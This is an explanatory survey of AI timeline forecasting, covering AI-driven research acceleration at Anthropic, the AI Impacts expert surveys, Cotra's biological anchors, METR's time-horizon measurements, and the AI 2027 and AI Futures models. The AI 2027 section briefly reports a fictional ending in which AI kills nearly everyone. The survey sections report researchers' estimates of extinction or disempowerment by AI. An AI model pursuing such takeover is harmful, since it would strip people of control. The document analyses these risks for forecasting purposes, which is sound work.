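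This conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. But they think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point, below either threshold. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

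Even a total above 1 might not last. If software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can only double its speed. Training may also need two processes that each use half the computing power. Making one of them use almost no computing power only doubles overall efficiency, and the other then limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect such *growth spurts* and think acceleration is more likely in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* goes further, arguing that a system can become good at solving problems only by encountering them in the world, which takes time and money. If so, a rapid takeoff in AI research might not make machines any better at nursing.

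### Anthropic's index and METR's investigation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers in about 20% of cases, and that fifteen months later they scored nearly the maximum on the same test. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that tests may not reflect how much real research AI does, or whether people can still oversee it.

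In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own AI research and development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

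The index measures who does the work, so it can't show how much faster the work goes. If the 26% used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising it takes time. The safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which was not enough to establish a sustained doubling.

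METR published stronger evidence on 5 November, after spending about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the reason, and its best guess was that AI's help with research explained much of the change.

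METR was less certain of the size of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, which includes September's figure of 1.5. He adds that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic had not released. METR warned that progress on messy tasks might not have sped up as much, and that earlier progress might have been faster than the records suggest.

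A doubling of pace is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the pace keeps rising while staff and computing power stay fixed, and AI companies have kept adding both. Even in the square-root case, doubling *k* would double the pace at once, but growth would then slow again. METR's result is therefore good evidence that the feedback exists and has become large, but much weaker evidence that it could sustain itself. Mowshowitz suggests that a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, but that extrapolation depends on another doubling following this one.

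METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the published version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drove the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that METR had found AI still unable to make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, although the pace could increase further by default.

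## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers (2016 to 2026)

The dates forecast in the 2012–13 survey depended partly on which groups were most willing to reply. AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) by inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and published the 2024 results in September 2026. The questions have stayed almost the same, so the rounds show how opinion has changed.

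The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061 in the first round and by 2042 in the fourth. The fourth round gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2098.

### Who answered which questions

The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and received 2,778 replies. Enthusiasts could not nominate themselves, but the researchers invited could choose not to reply.

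The survey has far more questions than one person would answer, so each respondent saw a random selection. For example, each person got four of the 39 questions about particular tasks, such as folding laundry. In 2023, the HLMI forecast used answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast used answers from 774. Both numbers are well below the total of 2,778 respondents, mainly because of the random selection. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, an average of 96% of the people who saw a normal question answered it.

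AI Impacts also used random assignment to test the wording. Half the respondents got the *fixed-probabilities* version, which asks how many years it will take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half got the *fixed-years* version, which asks how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last number is 40, because of a mistake in an early round that AI Impacts kept for consistency.) Each person kept the same version throughout the survey. Since the two halves are random samples of the same researchers, any large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

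The FAOL question, which asked for a date for all jobs, came at the end of a series. Respondents first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. The HLMI question had no such series before it.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts turns these answers into a single forecast as follows:

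1. Each respondent's answers give three points, and each point pairs a number of years with a probability.
2. A computer fits a *gamma distribution* to the three points. This is a family of smooth curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and rise towards 100%. Two numbers control the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches in time. The computer chooses the pair that makes the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's as small as possible in total.
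3. The computer averages all the respondents' curves, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, whereas Müller and Bostrom left such answers out. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the curve for a respondent who answered "never" therefore stays near zero and pulls the average down. The 100-million-year entries also make it senseless to average the years themselves. In 2023, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years.

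Suppose one respondent thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years and another thinks the same of 100 years. The simplest gamma curve is one in which the remaining doubt halves at regular intervals:

probability within *t* years = 1 − 2^(−t ÷ m)

Here *m* is the number of years the person gave for a 50% chance. After 26 years, the first respondent's curve has reached 83.5% and the second's 16.5%, so the average is 50%. The combined forecast is therefore 26 years, much less than the 55 years halfway between the two answers.

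Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and considered taking the median of the curves instead. In each year, the combined forecast is then the probability given by the middle respondent. With two respondents this changes nothing, because the median of two numbers is their average. A third respondent, who gives 50 years, makes the difference visible:

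| | Years to a 20% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent who gives 10 years | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Respondent who gives 50 years | 16 | 50 | 116 |
| Respondent who gives 100 years | 32 | 100 | 232 |
| Mean of the three curves | 8 | 34 | 125 |
| Median of the three curves | 16 | 50 | 116 |

The median is the middle respondent's answer, so if the most optimistic person changed her answer from 10 years to one, the median would stay the same and the mean would move earlier. The mean is also more spread out, reaching 20% sooner and 80% later than the median. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted. He preferred the median, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

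The choice hardly affects the 50% date for HLMI. It matters more for FAOL, which one large group of respondents thought almost impossible by 2100 and another thought almost certain, so an average near 50% describes the views of very few people. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the averaged FAOL curve did not reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski also criticised the gamma curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a respondent's answers, and he estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when he used curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

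### The dates in four rounds

| Round | Replies (response rate) | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | (somewhat above 15%) | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 (about 17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents for the analysis. Portfolio gives 2059 as the forecast year for HLMI in the 2022 round, as AI Impacts did at first. Grace and colleagues later changed it to 2060 after small corrections to their code and data.

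The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had added new venues to the 2023 survey, but this doesn't explain the change, because respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held very similar opinions to the rest. Grace and colleagues also found the change statistically significant among people who got the fixed-probabilities version. Researchers had changed their minds, and the new chatbots are the obvious explanation, though AI Impacts did not ask respondents for one.

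Their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both rounds, the 50% date moved earlier by one year on average. Most of these tasks were already less than ten years away, so few of their dates could have moved thirteen years earlier. But the dates for eleven of them moved later, as did those for fifteen of the eighteen that AI Impacts could compare with 2016. The thirteen-year change in the HLMI date therefore seems to reflect a change of view about AI in general more than revised forecasts for many particular tasks.

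Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years in the 2023 HLMI forecast. Answers to Hanson's informal version of this question had implied about two centuries. The newer estimate extrapolates from a short period, though, because the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years.

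AI Impacts also asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade if various inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress the most, as Kurzweil would expect. But they also thought that data, funding, researchers' effort and better algorithms had all contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%.

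### Fixed probabilities against fixed years

In 2023 the combined forecast for HLMI was 17 years away (2040) among people who got the fixed-probabilities version and 34 years away (2057) among those who got the fixed-years version. This gap is larger than the change in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The published date of 2047 combines the answers to both versions, and Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate.

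This framing effect has appeared in every round for which AI Impacts reports it. One reason may be that people asked for the year when the probability reaches 90% assume that there is one, while sceptics asked for a probability can easily enter 0%. AI Impacts gives both versions equal weight, so the effect does not undermine the trend between rounds. In 2023, even the group that gave later dates forecast a shorter wait than the 37 years forecast in the previous round.

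How a survey asks the question and combines the answers affects comparisons with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for the years matching fixed probabilities, and reported the median answers. The closest equivalent in the 2023 ESPAI is the median answer for a 50% chance among people who got the same version of the question, which was 20 years, or 2043. That is only three years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, although AI Impacts set a much higher bar.

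### Why all jobs take longer than all tasks

In every round, the forecast date for FAOL has been more than fifty years later than the one for HLMI, although the definitions suggest that the two should arrive at about the same time. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations, some of which can be tested with the data.

The first is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Suppose that respondents see no other difference between the two milestones. The chance of FAOL by a given year should then be at least the chance of no disruption multiplied by the chance of HLMI without one. Adamczewski's tables show that people who got the fixed-years version gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within twenty years, on average, and FAOL a 12.3% chance:

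12.3% ÷ 34.7% ≈ 35%

They would therefore have to think that a major disruption was at least 65% likely within twenty years. The ten-year answers imply a probability of at least 67% within ten years. Few researchers can have been that pessimistic about the future of science, so the condition explains at most part of the gap.

Respondents may also have taken tasks to mean things done on a computer and jobs to include physical work. The jobs they named as among the last to be automated make this explanation less convincing. Computer and mathematical occupations received the most answers (91), followed by scientists (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). AI researchers may well overrate the difficulty of their own kind of work, but most of them were evidently not thinking of manual trades.

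Some respondents may have given the date when employers would actually replace everyone, although the question told them to consider feasibility and not adoption. This is more plausible for jobs than for tasks, because jobs involve employers, unions and licences. The questions before FAOL could also have led respondents to consider more obstacles than the words "every task" would, by asking them when a machine could replace a surgeon, for example, and then to think of an even harder job.

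If the last explanation is right, respondents may have considered the later dates more carefully. But if they were thinking about adoption, the earlier dates are better forecasts of capability. AI Impacts could distinguish between these explanations by asking about the four jobs before the HLMI question, or by adding the condition about disruption to the FAOL question.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question and gives them equal weight. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% year moves from 2047 to 2073 mostly because he includes the FAOL answers; his other changes hardly affect it. He worried that readers would choose the date they liked better if given separate dates. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither.

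His combined date corrects that imbalance, but it isn't clear what event it refers to. If respondents understood the two questions differently, 2073 is halfway between forecasts of two different events. Quoting both dates is clumsier, but it shows readers how much the forecasts depend on the wording.

### What respondents expect after HLMI

Researchers' forecasts for HLMI moved earlier, but their views on takeoff changed little. In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, the median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI was 10% each time. The median chance of this happening within thirty years of HLMI was 50% in 2016 and 60% in the next two rounds. The most cited researchers in the 2012–13 survey had given similar answers.

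ESPAI respondents also divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

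Researchers gave an extremely bad outcome an average chance of 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The 2023 sample was larger and less self-selected, and its average was close to that of the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey and well below that survey's overall average of 18%. This supports the suspicion that enthusiasts had raised the overall average. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023.

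Zhang and colleagues ran a related survey with a reworded HLMI question in 2019. They invited 2,652 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS the year before, and 524 replied, according to Grace and colleagues. The median probability was 20% for an extremely good outcome and 2% for an extremely bad one. The 20% matches the 2016 ESPAI, but the 2% is below the 5% ESPAI found in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Both surveys drew on the same two conferences, so the reworded question may explain the lower figure, although the people who chose to reply could also have differed.

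A separate question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2022 and 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 10% in 2024. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one to the next. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already given at least 10%, so only a few more in every hundred had to do so for the median to move from 5% to 10%.

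Other versions of the question show how rough these numbers are. In 2023, one randomly assigned group estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment for any reason, and another estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. A third group considered only the next hundred years, and its median was also 5%.

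Some critics suspect that people write 5% when they mean a tiny probability. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave probabilities of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower if they first saw examples of very unlikely events. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. This is a good defense of the median. Many respondents also gave much higher numbers. In 2024, with the three versions of the question combined, 26% put the chance at 25% or more. That makes it hard to believe that the typical answer was meant to express a negligible risk.

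AI Impacts deliberately asked about disempowerment as well as extinction because it wanted to cover disasters in which some people survive. It acknowledges that the results don't show how much of the probability respondents assigned to extinction alone. Headlines that report a 10% chance of extinction are therefore inaccurate.

AI Impacts asked respondents how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years, and the more familiar problems ranked highest. In 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figures for two problems involving powerful AI with badly set goals were 46% and 43%. In 2023, the fewest respondents expressed extreme concern about people struggling to find meaning after machines had taken over nearly all work,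 the subject of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*. This isn't surprising, since the question covered only thirty years and the same survey's forecast for full automation of labor was more than ninety years away.

The respondents disagreed about the best pace for AI progress. In 2024, 34% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said slower progress would, and 29% chose the current speed. They agreed more about safety research. The share who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 72% in 2024.

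### Who did not answer

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and their views may have differed from those of the people who did. In 2023 AI Impacts tried to reduce the risk of bias by sending several reminders, offering $50 for taking part, and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". That description gave people who were especially worried about AI, or especially dismissive of it, little reason to expect questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over those questions.

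Respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. This is AI Impacts' best evidence about bias in the risk figures, since people who had hardly thought about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it. Only about 10% of respondents said that it had been a particular interest of theirs. Worried researchers were probably keener to reply, but there were too few of them to produce the median.

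Differences in response rates by region and gender could also affect the results. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and in 2023 they expected HLMI eleven years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. Women were about 66% as likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of invitees.

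These checks can't rule out that respondents differ from non-respondents in ways unrelated to country, gender or interest in risk. A researcher who thinks all long-range forecasting is worthless might throw the invitation away whatever it says, as Dreyfus did with Müller and Bostrom's. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why. Only twelve did, and two of them included worries about the effects of such research among their reasons. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10% that year, and most of AI Impacts' checks are on the 2023 round.

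The sample probably has too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts attributes this to these companies now publishing less at the six venues. Their absence affects the forecast dates more than it would have in 2016, because company staff can see models and internal data that academics cannot. Including more of them would probably have moved the HLMI date earlier. But they may be too optimistic, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, and many would profit from it.

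### Nearly two years between answers and publication

The respondents in the last round answered in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026. The respondents therefore made their forecasts before AI had begun to do much of the work of AI research, and the events of 2026 could not have influenced their answers.

Extending the trend is not a reliable way to correct for the delay, because four rounds are too few to establish a steady rate. The HLMI date moved by only one year in the six years between the first and second rounds. It then moved thirteen years earlier between the second and third rounds and five years earlier between the third and fourth, though each of these intervals was only a little over a year.

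A more recent poll is too small and too different to fill the gap. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition doesn't cover physical work or cost, so someone could believe that AGI already exists and still expect HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, in 2042.

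## Forecasts from computing power and task length (2020 to 2026)

Since 2020, some forecasters have moved away from surveys and returned to extrapolating measured trends, as Kurzweil did with his law of accelerating returns. But they now give probability distributions and test how much each assumption changes the predicted date. They first extrapolated the computing power that companies use to train AI systems. Since 2025 they have relied more on the length of the tasks that AI can complete and, most recently, on how much AI speeds up AI research.

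### Cotra's biological anchors

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to report on when human-level AI would arrive. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) forecast the arrival of transformative AI rather than HLMI. She warned that her answer might contain errors and asked readers not to share the main graphs widely.

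Kurzweil and Moravec had estimated how much computing power it takes to run a mind, whereas Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train one. The earlier forecasts measured hardware and assumed that software would keep up. Cotra's relies less on that assumption, because a neural network acquires most of its abilities in training rather than from code that programmers write. In 2020 the most advanced AI was GPT-3, which took about 10²³ operations to train.

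Nobody knew how many operations transformative AI would need, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

- The *lifetime anchor* is the computing a human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), that comes to 10²⁴.
- The *evolution anchor* is the computing done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations.
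- Three *neural network anchors* assume a network that does about as much computing per second as the brain. They differ in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well, from seconds to years.
- The *genome anchor* assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

The last four anchors fall between the first two. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assigned a 10% probability to all the anchors being far too low.

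She then projected what the largest training project could afford. She assumed that the computing a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years, that spending would double about every two years until it reached a small share of the economy, and that better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10³⁵ operations with the methods of 2020. That is 10¹² times as many as GPT-3, or about 40 doublings:

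40 ÷ (1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/2.5) = 40 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 31 years

This gives 2051, close to Cotra's median of about 2050. The calculation has the same form as Kurzweil's, but Cotra's threshold is a distribution. The lowest and highest anchors are about 56 doublings apart, or 43 years at this rate, so most of the spread in her dates comes from her uncertainty about the threshold.

In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research might be enough. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her premises were impressively correct but her conclusion was twenty years too late. "Too late" here means later than people now expect, since transformative AI has not arrived. Faster progress in algorithms could explain much of the difference. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their main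 estimate, the sum above gives 16 years, or a date of 2036.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the other. In the same way, knowing how much food a goose needs to cross the Atlantic would not have helped anyone predict when people would build an airliner. Researchers with the right ideas might need less computing than any of the anchors suggested, while no affordable amount might be enough for researchers with the wrong ones. Moravec had also compared machines with brains, and his dates had not held up.

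Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended the model on his blog, Cold Takes, by saying that it was never meant to pinpoint the most likely year. He argued that a breakthrough in algorithms could bring transformative AI much sooner, and that the anchors show roughly when researchers could afford to get there by training alone. This is a good defence of the model as a rough upper limit, but it also means that many readers were wrong to treat 2050 as a best guess.

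### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures what AI can do instead of what it costs to train. A model's *50% time horizon*, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it, is the time that people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. Most tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
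2. It averages the times of the people who succeeded, using the geometric mean. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on experts' estimates.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer.

The curve can be written like this, where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls:

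probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. When an AI can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

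Frontier models' time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short.

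That month METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. METR now warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Its original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. When a model can do most of the longest ones, the curve relating success rate to task length reaches 50% beyond the range of the data, and a few extra successes or failures can change the estimate a lot.

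Statisticians have also questioned the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models progressed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. A doubling time estimated with data from those years may therefore be too short for longer tasks.

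The human testers' times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, and METR has not published the data needed to check this.

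### From 16 hours to a working month

Suppose that the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

This takes about 14 months if AI's horizon doubles every four months, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven. The table also covers a stricter standard of success and a kind of work in which AI's horizon is a hundred times shorter.

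| What reaches 167 hours | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on METR's kind of task | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 80% success on the same tasks, if *β* is 1 | 5.4 | January 2028 | May 2029 |
| 50% success where the horizon is 100 times shorter | 10.0 | July 2029 | January 2032 |

An employer would not keep a programmer who failed half of her assignments, so a forecast might require 80% success instead. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so reaching a given task length at 80% takes two more doublings. METR finds that the 80% horizon has grown at a very similar rate, so the higher standard mostly delays the date. But the gap can be much wider. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software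 tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A 50% horizon of one working year and a 90% horizon of one working day would differ by a factor of 250, compared with a factor of nine if *β* is 1.

Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. METR found that AI did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole work. METR also measured task length by timing people who were new to each project, so someone who knows the project would probably finish a two-hour task faster.

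OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed at real work inside the company. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Their 50% horizon in October was therefore shorter than about four hours, well below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for a different company's model seven months earlier. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

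In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He finds that the length of OpenAI's real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than these extrapolations predict.

Putting OpenAI's figures into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam. But OpenAI's figures start at two hours, far above those 80% horizons, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as they improved. The evidence is therefore stronger for a large gap in the level of the horizon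 than for a gap in how fast the 50% horizon grows.

METR has begun to include messier work in its evaluations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers need similar skills to choose what to work on.

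The largest step is from software to all work. METR found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though with weaker data. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the trend holds everywhere, an area where the horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of just over two years at the faster rate. But a trend in software is weak evidence that robots will improve as quickly, so even an accurate date for month-long programming tasks would be little help in predicting when a machine could nurse a patient.

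### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. AI takes over the company's programming and then its research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the story as going from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In one of the story's two endings, the race between companies and countries continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, developers slow down and people keep control.

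Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. A detailed story is always less likely than a vague one. The team based the timeline on Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but they did not all expect the same dates. The accompanying model gave a median of December 2028 for a *superhuman coder*, while Lifland's own median was 2030.

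One version of that model extended METR's trend to the horizon that the authors thought a superhuman coder would need. It allowed each doubling to take less time than the one before. If each takes 10% less, the total time for all of them is limited:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

AI then reaches every finite horizon within 40 months. The argument for such a curve is that an AI able to do any task a person can do would have no finite horizon, so the trend must steepen at some point. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the trend steepens or by how much. METR found that for models released up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

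In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that its assumption of this steepening had very little support in the data. Lifland corrected the model and moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because a study had found that AI tools slowed programmers down. He had moved his median again, to 2035, by January 2026.

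### The AI Futures model

The group's next model, from December 2025, starts from *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The main inputs are growth in computing power, the number of human researchers, how much AI speeds up coding, and AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing experiments. Faster research raises effective compute, which makes AI better at research. The model gives dates for several milestones:

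- An *automated coder* (AC) exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is less than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, because it leaves out physical work.

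METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the model for having 33 parameters. One of them sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and changing it could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight. A model with fewer parameters is easier to check but can leave out something important.

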